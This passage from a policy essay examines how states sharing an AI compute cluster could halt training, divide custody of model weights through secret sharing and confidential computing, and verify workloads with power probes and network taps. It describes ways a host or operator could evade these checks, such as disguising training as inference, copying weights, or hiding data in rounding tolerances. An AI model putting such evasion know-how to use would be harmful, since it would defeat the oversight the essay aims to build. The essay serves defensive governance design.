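If the members want to lower the largest permitted training run from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP, engineers write a software update and publish its source code. Each member checks the code and, if satisfied, signs the update. The security processors install the update only if it carries enough signatures.

Each set of rules expires after perhaps three months. That suits gradual changes but, as the table shows, is far too long for stopping a run. A cluster would need both slow updates and short licences. The rules could require a current licence for large training runs but not for smaller jobs.

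The fallback rules for a deadlock could be as simple as a limit on how many chips can work together. Petrie and colleagues would let chips return to the fallback rules permanently, which would protect owners against increasingly strict updates.

The scheme assumes that every participant trusts the security processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply one, and the chip would lock if their results differed. A hidden flaw would have to exist in both processors to be exploited. They advise against letting one bloc build the only processor for the other's chips, because that bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict the chips.

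They would also have inspectors test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If somebody had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 100, the chance would be less than 10%. Sampling therefore protects better against a host secretly freeing a whole cluster than against the theft of a model, which may take only one compromised device.

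### What engineers have built

Operators use schedulers, network controls and circuit breakers every day, but the parts that could overrule a host are much less advanced. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that IBM and Private Machines were selling tamper-responsive enclosures with the highest rating under the American FIPS standard. These enclosures protect small cryptographic processors, whereas AI chips produce far more heat and need faster connections. The H100 can encrypt data that it exchanges with the rest of its server, and Amazon already uses special network cards to separate its cloud customers from one another.

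In 2024, researchers were building a FlexHEG prototype from standard parts for less than $5,000 per unit. They intended it as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet all the security requirements. The researcher David Dalrymple originally proposed FlexHEG as a chip that would enforce internationally agreed rules automatically, with no software bugs and no possibility of tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that important parts of this are probably infeasible in early versions, for both political and technical reasons.

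Assessments of physical security have also become more cautious. The 2024 report said it was unclear whether states could break into the best enclosures, while *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says they probably can, though the cost per device is unknown. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware in their plan isn't ready to deploy. Petrie expects that designing and manufacturing new chips will take years, and that replacing the old ones will take longer. For now, a vote to halt a shared cluster would depend on equipment that the host controls.

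### China's suspicions about the H20

Even the possibility of a remote switch can cause a diplomatic dispute. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip the company had developed to comply with American export limits. Washington had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. The regulator also pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, according to China Daily (2025).

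Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor for remote access or control, and neither report describes a test that found one in an H20. The denial does little to settle the question, because a manufacturer that had installed a backdoor would also deny it.

A shared cluster of American-designed chips would raise the same suspicion. China might accept a switch that both countries controlled but still worry about a second one that only Washington knew of. An open design and joint inspection of the factories would help. The FlexHEG security processor might also help, because a secret command sent over the network would have to pass through it to reach the AI chip.

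### Objections to building a switch

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia goes beyond its denial and argues that kill switches in general create single points of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence reduced users' trust. Nvidia compares a kill switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

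The comparison fits ordinary customers better than a joint project, whose participants would all know about the switch and would have joined partly to get it. Nvidia accepts optional software controls that the user can operate. Its warning about single points of failure is more serious, because a cluster that needs constant permission to run can stop when nobody intended it to.

Lost communications are the simplest way a cluster could shut down by accident. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. If somebody destroyed all the signing keys, the chips would become useless, so the participants should keep encrypted copies in several places. Faulty security blocks could also stop legitimate work, though chip companies already test many other third-party circuits for similar faults. These precautions make an accidental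 shutdown unlikely and, in most cases, temporary. Destructive responses to tampering need more caution, because a false alarm would permanently ruin a chip.

Requiring more signatures makes it harder for outsiders to forge permission for a run but easier for them to shut the cluster down. If the chips required six signatures out of nine, a thief with one key could not approve a run, but an attacker could stop the cluster by keeping any four members from signing. Specialised hardware for storing keys helps against theft, and separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage, but neither would help much against an attack on the members' communications. The best protection against such an attack is again a licence that lasts long enough for repairs.

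Partners are harder to guard against than outsiders because they help design the system and have legitimate access to it. A hostile partner could hide a flaw in the security blocks, refuse to sign licences, or try to set off the tamper response on many chips at once. Petrie and colleagues list resistance to such mass attacks as a requirement for any finished design. Inspections and duplicate processors would make hidden flaws less likely. Hardware cannot detect whether a partner is refusing to sign out of fear or malice, so members would have to settle such cases through their voting rules and dispute procedure.

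Nvidia also notes that its chips run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. This is a good reason not to put the same switch in every chip, but a shared cluster could require licences only for its own machines. The risk to civilian services is greater if hospitals or tax offices use models that run on the cluster. Licensing the training chips separately from those that serve users would keep these services running during a halt. Petrie suggests that later versions of the off-switch could use licences for particular models or workloads, which would achieve the same separation without dividing the chips.

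### American chip-security bills

The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress is close to passing, concerns where chips are and would not create a way to stop them. The bill was introduced in May 2025 and is meant to prevent chip smuggling to China. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

Exporters could comply through inspections, company declarations or software that estimates a chip's location from a signal's travel time. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's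 Fleet Intelligence software can track where processors are, and on 30 November 2026 the company announced that specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use it, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

An earlier version of the bill would have ordered a study of additional mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. By June 2026, the text that Huizenga (2026) offered in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* stated that nothing in it directed the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that might hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch". Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in *The Chip Security Act*, describe this as an explicit ban, but the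 wording still allows manufacturers to install a switch voluntarily.

In early December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the bill needed to be included in the annual defence package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century. Two other measures in the package would restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Senate has passed a separate bill to reward people who report smuggling, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

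The version of the bill that the House committee approved allows a year for the first location requirements to take effect, up from 180 days in the original, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Stronger mechanisms might take about four years. The June text exempts chips inside the United States, so it would not apply to a shared cluster there.

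## Dividing custody of the trained model

A halt order has no effect on a copy of the model that has already left the facility. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit connection could send it abroad in under half an hour. A host that planned to expel its partners would copy the weights first and then run the model on machines that no partner could stop. Even if chip licences lasted only one day, the host would have ample time to make the copy.

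AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) warned that protecting weights from foreign states would take more security than anyone has ever achieved. Protecting them in a shared cluster is harder still, because some of those states are partners with staff inside the facility.

### Splitting the key

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan would let two-thirds of the founders unlock the encrypted weights. MacAskill includes the idea only "if technically feasible", and a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project* suggests using Shamir's secret sharing.

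MacAskill would give each founder a part of the encrypted weights. It is simpler to encrypt the weights with one key, a random number of perhaps 256 bits, and divide only the key. In Shamir's method each share is as large as the secret, so dividing a 2-terabyte file of weights among nine founders would produce 18 terabytes of shares, while each share of the key would fit on a slip of paper.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. It calculates modulo 17, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. The members receive these shares:

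- Member 1 gets f(1) = 10.
- Member 2 gets f(2) = 13.
- Member 3 gets f(3) = 16.

The secret is f(0), which no member receives. Two points determine a line, so members 1 and 2 can together work out that the line rises by 3 at each step and that f(0) = 10 − 3 = 7. Members 1 and 3 find a rise of 6 over two steps and get the same answer.

Member 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If it were 12, the slope would be 15, because 12 + 15 = 27, which leaves 10 after subtracting 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so one share reveals nothing about the secret, no matter how much computing power Member 1 has. For a real key, the computer replaces 17 with a prime number larger than any possible key.

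### Six founders out of nine

A rule requiring six of nine replaces the line with a curve,

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

where s is the key and the other five coefficients are random. Six points determine the curve, while five leave every possible key equally likely.

The United States would hold one of the nine shares of the decryption key, despite owning 52% of the organisation. Opening the model would take six shares, so the United States would need five allies, while any six of the eight allies could open it without the United States. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the United States could initially approve a release of the weights by itself, but it could not decrypt them by itself, so the key would protect the allies better than the treaty.

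Any four founders can block access by withholding their shares, and the model is lost if four shares are lost. If each founder has an independent 5% chance of losing its share, the chance of losing four or more is about 0.06%. If the scheme needed all nine shares, the chance of losing the model would be 37%. While at least six shares survive, the founders can repair a loss by recovering the key, encrypting the model under a new one and issuing new shares. They should do the same when a member leaves, although its old share and five others could still decrypt any old copy.

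Refusal is harder to deal with than loss, because a member that refuses may want something in return. A member could also submit a false share. If member 3 in the small example submitted 15 instead of 16, members 1 and 3 would calculate a secret of 16, and member 1 could not detect the lie. More elaborate versions of the method let members check each other's shares.

The basic method is also vulnerable whenever the key is whole. Whoever generates the key could keep a copy, and so could the owner of the computer on which six founders first combine their shares. Anyone with a copy could then use the key without ever asking the founders again.

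### When the model is running

Secret sharing protects a model in storage, but ordinary chips need unencrypted weights to train or run it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the weights normally sit unencrypted in the server's memory and travel unencrypted between chips. Anyone with physical access, or enough control over the software, can read them. Because a useful model runs continuously, dividing the encryption key would protect little more than the backups.

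Confidential computing narrows this gap by creating a protected area inside the processors, called a trusted execution environment, where the operator can run a program but cannot read or alter it. The hardware encrypts data that passes between processors. It also provides signed evidence, called attestation, that a chip is genuine and has loaded the expected software.

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *EnclaveX*, built a system that releases keys only after checking this evidence:

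1. The model's owner writes a policy listing the approved software and hardware.
2. When a server starts, it sends signed reports on its software and GPUs to a key service, which itself runs in protected hardware.
3. The server then measures the AI program and sends a signed record of the result.
4. If everything matches the policy, the key service sends the decryption key to the program.

The key goes only to the program because otherwise an administrator could log in to the protected virtual machine and read its contents. In a shared cluster, that administrator would work for the operator.

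The founders of a cluster could adapt this by sending six shares to the key service, which would reassemble the key where no founder could see it. Nobody appears to have built such a system for a group of states. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described shared control through protected hardware as hypothetical and asked for demonstrations. Aarne, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, writes that much of the attestation technology exists but lacks the precise standards that an agreement would need.

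The allies would also have to trust the manufacturers. The evidence in *EnclaveX* depends on certificates from Intel and Nvidia, both American companies, while Forethought's scheme is meant to guard against the United States. If the US government obtained the companies' signing keys, it could presumably pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) identify two further limits in *From Models to Services*. Attackers may infer secrets through side channels, such as the time an operation takes, and customers cannot turn on the protection or check the evidence unless the provider lets them. A treaty could require the operator to cooperate, but a host state that has seized the building can study the chips for as long as it likes.

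### The cost of protected hardware

Engineers can now protect a finished model while it runs with little loss of performance, if they set the protection up well. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1–3% on Nvidia's B200 chips, though it could be 30–40% with standard software. Schambach and colleagues found a loss of 35–63% with a small model on an older H200, but the loss shrank as the chip handled more requests at once.

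Overhead is higher for training because the hardware must encrypt every exchange between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that training on eight GPUs took 10–13% longer, or 24% longer with a low-precision number format. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), training steps on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and one model still took about three times as long after tuning. The experiments used different models and ways of dividing the work, so the gap between their results isn't a reliable measure of progress.

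If the 10–13% figure held for a $6.6 billion training run, and cost rose in proportion to training time, protection would add roughly $660–860 million. That might be an acceptable price for joint custody, but Asad and Grunseid used a single server, and they note that protection blocks the direct route between GPUs and the network, forcing data onto a slower one. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system extends protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs. A cluster of 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 such racks, and traffic between them could still be a bottleneck.

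### Computing on the shares themselves

Secure multi-party computation lets the members calculate with a secret without putting it back together. In the earlier example, the members hold 10, 13 and 16 as shares of 7. Suppose they also hold 7, 12 and 0 as shares of 2, from the line 2 + 5x. Each member adds its own two shares, which gives 0, 8 and 16 modulo 17. Any two of these results are enough to recover 9, the sum of 7 and 2, without revealing either of those numbers.

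Multiplication is harder because, if each member multiplies its two shares, the results lie on a curve instead of a line, and two members can no longer recover the answer. The members must exchange messages to get back to a line. A large language model does billions of multiplications for every word, along with other operations that need even more messages. The arithmetic itself is also slow. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that small networks ran 50–200 times slower even when one machine did all the work.

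This method would give the founders unusually strong control, because the model could not produce any output unless enough of them took part. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) considered it for models that need every party's consent each time they run or learn. They ruled out both this method and homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, because they were too slow for training large networks.

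Both are still far too slow. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems and found that the largest model tested had 13 billion weights. It also projected how long larger models would take to produce one token (a word or part of one).

| System and method | 7–13 billion weights (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
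|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two servers, keys prepared in advance | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| NEXUS: homomorphic encryption, 32 requests together | 52 seconds | 8 minutes | 44 minutes |
| PUMA: three servers with secret shares | 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee: both techniques combined | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the tests used different hardware and security assumptions. Even at SIGMA's speed, a 500-token answer from the largest model would take more than two days. Das and colleagues estimate that private computation on a model with 70 billion weights requires between a thousand and a hundred thousand times the resources of ordinary computation. If training were only a thousand times slower, a 289-day run would take about 790 years.

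Newer systems are faster, but they don't necessarily protect the model's weights, which the founders want protected. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) ran a model with 8 billion weights on a 64-token input in 10.6 seconds, using 160 gigabytes of single-use key material. Their design hides the user's input but normally treats the weights as public.

Martic and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs less computation, in which each party holds different layers of the model. One party runs its layers and passes the result to the next, so either can stop the work by refusing to run its layers. But a party that holds most of the model could retrain the missing part. In tests on image-recognition and game-playing models, the difficulty of retraining depended more on the type and position of the missing layers than on how many weights they contained. The tests gave only upper limits on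 that difficulty, since faster methods of retraining probably exist. Splitting the model would be a poor safeguard against a host with plenty of chips.

### Copies saved during training

Dividing the key to the finished model does not protect the model if the operator has kept a readable copy from the day before. An operator that saved a checkpoint every hour during a 90-day run would create 2,160 partly trained models, and an orderly halt would add another. The late checkpoints would be nearly as good as the final version.

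The protected hardware should encrypt each checkpoint before writing it to storage. But large clusters suffer frequent hardware failures, and asking six founding governments for their key shares after each one would severely disrupt training. The key service could instead reload checkpoints automatically onto approved machines in the same cluster, and require six founders' shares to use a checkpoint anywhere else. After a halt, it should not reload anything until the members have voted to restart.

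### Release to members' own facilities

Members will eventually want to use the model in their own countries. It is safest for the group to keep the weights in the cluster and offer access over a network, but members could then lose access, as European users did in June 2026. If each member receives a readable copy instead, nobody can cut off its access or stop it from altering the model or passing it on.

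As a compromise, protected hardware could let members run the model at their own sites without direct access to the weights. The Future of Life Institute's *hardware backed compute governance* describes a demonstration of this arrangement with the company Mithril Security. The founders could make the decryption keys expire, as chip licences do, and choose a period long enough that a dispute would not immediately cut off a member's hospitals from the model. However, each new site would give a thief another set of chips to attack, and one successful attack would expose the whole model.

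### Destroying the model when the project ends

MacAskill's draft treaty makes the organisation the owner of its models but doesn't specify what happens to them if the organisation dissolves. If every copy is encrypted, the members can destroy the model without finding all the copies, by erasing their shares of the key and wiping the key from the key service and any chips still using it.

Nobody can prove that a founding government has not kept a secret copy of its share. But under a six-of-nine rule, at least six founders would have to keep such copies and combine them to recover the model, whereas a single founder could cheat alone if each held a readable copy of the model.

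Any four founders could also destroy the model without the others' consent by destroying their own shares, since the remaining five cannot open it. Members that regard the model as a dangerous weapon may welcome this. Members that have built public services around it would probably want destruction to require more founders, and they could arrange this by keeping sealed backups of the shares with other members. But every backup would make it easier for a smaller group to collect six shares and open the model.

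## How participants can check workloads without seeing secrets

A member of a shared cluster can hold a share of the key and a right to stop the machines without knowing what is running on them. If state C declares that it is training a medical model, the other members could read its code, data and logs to make sure it isn't training a tool for attacking power grids. C would have good reasons to refuse, because the data include patients' records and a partner could quickly copy years of research. The company that runs the cluster also has trade secrets, and people who use its models don't expect foreign officials to read their questions.

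### What the operator could disclose

Members can often accept less than full access. The table starts with the least revealing disclosure. One row mentions hashes, which are short strings of digits calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash.

| What the members receive | What they can establish | What they still can't tell |
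|---|---|---|
| Total chip hours and electricity use | How busy the cluster was | What the chips were doing |
| Type of work: training, serving users or neither | Whether anyone trained a model during an agreed pause | Which model, and for what purpose |
| A list of jobs, with the size of each in FLOP | Whether the declared jobs stay under an agreed limit | Whether the list is true |
| Hashes of the cluster's records | Whether the operator has altered the records since | Anything about their content |
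| Results of tests that a sealed machine runs on the records | Whether sampled work matches its declaration and passes the tests | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Full training code, data and outputs | How the developers built the model | Whether it has dangers that nobody looked for |

How much members need to know about a workload depends on what they have promised each other. They can check a pause in all training by knowing little more than the type of work being run. Checking a ban on particular uses, such as designing weapons, is far more demanding because someone or something has to examine the content.

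### What the electricity supply reveals

A chip draws current in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it runs a finished one, which is called inference. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models they had left out when developing it. If the probe belonged to the inspectors, an operator could not fake its readings as it could the chip's own usage counters.

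The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed it by 28–69%. The detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without learning from examples of them. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time until the researchers added a rule to look for the brief dip in power when the model's weights change, which raised the rate to at least 98%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes a method that needs no examples of cheating, because it learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. On one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be harmless.

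The method depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to a recording of 340 such stretches of permitted work, the monitor completely missed the hardest test case and gave no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and then test the monitor with undeclared work. The experiment used only one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than leading models.

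One power meter for a whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) tested this idea on simulated power data. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best disguise tested escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but in only 13% of runs observed over a full day. In small trials, it also required 93–267% more compute for the same result. The method has not yet been tested on measurements from a real cluster.

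Power readings are much weaker evidence of how much work the chips did. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much this energy varies on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. It fell to 5.9% under the tightest conditions they considered, which included letting the inspectors rerun the declared work.

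### The MIRI design, step by step

Reruns are central to a system that Naci Cankaya of MIRI outlined in 2026. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, wants to support rules such as "run only approved models", for which total compute and the split between training and inference are too coarse. The paper is a working draft that asks experts to point out its mistakes. In a shared cluster, its system would work like this:

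1. Engineers put recording devices, called network taps, on every link between a group of AI chips and the outside world.
2. The taps calculate hashes of all the traffic and send only the hashes to the members. A splitter in the fibre gives the operator an identical copy, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. The operator stores the traffic itself and writes a manifest, which declares what job each stretch of hashes belongs to.
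4. Days or months later, a member picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to a verification cluster inside the same data centre.
5. The operator supplies the original traffic for those hashes, along with the settings for repeating the work.
6. The verification cluster checks that the traffic matches the hashes, reruns the job and compares the results. Other programs then test whether the job broke a rule.
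7. At least three separate sets of computers do all this in parallel. If they agree, the verification cluster releases a minimal verdict, such as the list of hashes that passed.

Suppose the operator declares that a group of chips spent an hour answering doctors' questions with C's medical model. A member challenges a hash from that hour. The verification cluster runs the declared model on the recorded question. If the model produces the recorded answer, that part of the declaration was true. The member learns this without seeing the question, the answer or the model.

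If the operator can't produce the traffic, or the traffic doesn't match the hash, the operator has failed the check. A rerun that gives a different answer is more ambiguous, because the operator may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the parallel computers disagree, nothing leaves the verification cluster and both sides investigate. Somebody could deliberately cause such a failure to leak one bit of information, so the parties would agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate.

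The system records traffic rather than computation, so it would not directly detect a job whose results never left the chips. Cankaya suggests filling spare memory with random data and demanding pieces of it at short notice, which would leave little memory for a hidden job. Training is also harder to monitor than inference. The taps could surround a few hundred chips at a time for inference, but for training they would have to surround perhaps the whole cluster, or record the much heavier traffic between chips.

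### Avoiding chips that both sides must trust

Cankaya advises against the alternative of designing one secure chip that all the members trust to report accurately, because nobody can reliably prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden flaw. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical impurities in its silicon. The layout stays the same, and even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change.

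In MIRI's design, the operator, the members doing the checking, and a third party each have their own set of computers in the verification cluster. Each party trusts only its own set and checks the output of the others. To falsify a verdict, a cheat would have to compromise all three sets in the same way. The parties need to jointly inspect only some simple optical parts, such as fused-glass splitters and one-way links.

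Rerunning large models still requires fast AI chips, which perhaps no party fully trusts. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple device give the fast chip the inputs but withhold the operator's declared answer. A compromised chip then couldn't copy that answer and would have to do the calculation. The small device would compare the chip's result with the declared answer.

Avoiding trusted chips means relying heavily on guards. They have to watch who enters the building, inspect the cables and monitor radio signals, since a hidden transmitter would bypass every tap. The verification cluster needs even stricter protection because it handles the operator's weights and users' data on machines that belong partly to other states.

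Cryptography could eventually make the verification cluster unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can show that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. One system takes about 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya calculates that 100 such chips, in a fleet of 200,000, could prove about 11,000 requests a day. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips round fractions, so the proven results don't exactly match the chips' output.

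### How many checks are enough

Checking a small random sample can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose the records consist of many segments, such as single answers to users, and a fraction *p* of them are undeclared or falsely declared. One random check misses the false segments with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* checks all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

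1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1% and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Checks | 1% of segments false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% |

As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/*p* checks. The total number of segments hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a cluster ten times the size needs no more checks for the same *p*.

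It may need more for the same level of safety, though. One per cent of a 10²⁷ FLOP training run is 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit Al Ramiah and colleagues suggested for a whole training run. The members would have to choose *p* based on how much hidden work could do serious harm, and estimating that involves some guessing about future algorithms.

Persistent cheating is much easier to catch than a single incident. If the operator misdeclares 0.1% of its work every day, 300 daily checks have a 26% chance of exposing it on the first day and a 95% chance within ten days. But if there is only one forbidden answer among a million honest ones, even 3,000 checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding it.

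Rechecking inference takes little computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that 3,200 checks of typical requests to a large model would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The example cluster of 100,000 chips does about a million times as much work in a day. Rechecking training takes more computation because each segment is bigger. If a 10²⁷ FLOP run consisted of a million equal segments, 3,000 checks would repeat 0.3% of it, which is nearly a day's work for the whole cluster. The operator would also have to keep enough partly trained copies of the model for the reruns to start from.

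### When an honest rerun gives a different answer

This arithmetic assumes that honest work always passes the check. But the same program can give slightly different results from one run to the next, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can vary.

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different totals from the same numbers, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, then adds the result to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. An AI chip adds huge quantities of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it is processing together.

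Suppose this makes one honest rerun in a thousand fail. Then 3,000 checks of an honest operator would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, the same as if the operator had misdeclared 0.1% of its work. The members could accept near matches instead, but then a dishonest operator could hide information in the differences they had agreed to ignore. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even a tight tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 bits per token of output. In the worst case, that could let an operator smuggle a 1-terabyte model out of a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips in under three days.

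Experiments from June 2026 suggest that checks on inference may not need to allow for any differences between runs. Cankaya found that repeated runs gave identical results, to the last bit, if the type of chip, the model's weights, the division of work among chips, the software, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator would need to log one extra number for each step. The exceptions were a few models in compressed formats, whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

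The rerun doesn't need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how several types of Nvidia chip round their results. In one test on a model with 4 billion weights, all 71 million intermediate values matched.

These experiments did not cover training, which the members of a joint cluster would most want to check. Some of the extra operations in training may add numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can choose predictable versions of these operations, and Cankaya notes that leading developers already prefer them for stability. It is still unknown whether a verification cluster could exactly repeat part of a run that used thousands of chips.

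### A neutral building, or several layers

MIRI's design would put a verification cluster inside each data centre, so that secrets never leave the premises, even in encrypted form. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. The operator would send it encrypted data, the other side would send its tests, and only the results would come out. Neither could see what the other had sent, so the operator couldn't prepare a model to pass the tests.

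A single neutral site is easier to guard than dozens of small ones, but one successful break-in could expose every participant's secrets. The parties would also have to agree on a location and on hardware they all trusted, which is the problem MIRI's parallel computers are meant to avoid. If a project has only one or two large data centres, an on-site verification cluster would be almost as easy to guard, so the project has less reason to send data elsewhere.

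The Oxford proposal leaves open how to produce the hashes. Confidential computing could produce them on chips that already have the feature, while network devices could produce them for any chip. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install the network devices in perhaps several months of focused work, whereas new features inside AI chips would take several years to spread.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, warns against relying on any one of these methods. It describes six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself. Three layers that each caught half of all violations would together catch 87.5% if they failed independently.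 Sensors and taps that depended on the same corrupt guard would not fail independently.

The layers that rely on people are also the quickest to set up. An engineer who sees a forbidden project can report it without any new hardware. But Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well whistleblowing would work, since that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

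### What exists so far

Most of the parts are similar to existing commercial products. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, has used 60 devices to record and timestamp its trading traffic, according to Cankaya. An inspector of an AI cluster would need much stronger guarantees, because a state might tamper with the recorder or try to send information without it being recorded.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a recorder for that purpose. It also rewrites unused parts of each message and evens out the timing so that neither can carry a hidden signal. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. They cite other teams' equipment that has reached such speeds, but nobody has yet built and tested the recorder itself. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing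 a small team of engineers for a few months. MIRI's target for the full system is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

Few people are working on this. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 participants largely agreed on the outline of a system that combines declared work, retrofitted devices and a verification cluster that can send out very little information. They were still planning small demonstrations. Cankaya found essentially no community in China working on how to verify an AI treaty, which is a serious gap if Chinese officials are to trust the equipment.

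### Whose privacy the checks protect

MIRI's design protects the operator and its customers from the other members, but it does less to protect customers from the operator. The operator would have to keep customers' questions and answers for as long as the members could demand a check. Those archives would be a target for thieves, and they would include data that some users would otherwise expect the operator to delete.

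The tests also determine how intrusive the checks are. A program that only confirms which model answered a question reveals almost nothing about the person who asked it. But Cankaya wants the verification cluster to be able to run any program, including AI inspectors that read outputs for signs of forbidden use, and to search old records again as the software improves. A cluster that can do this could also search for political dissidents. The design could require both sides to approve each program. That would stop one government from spying on the other's citizens, but the two governments could still approve programs that spy on their own citizens, which is a version of the surveillance objection to Plan A.

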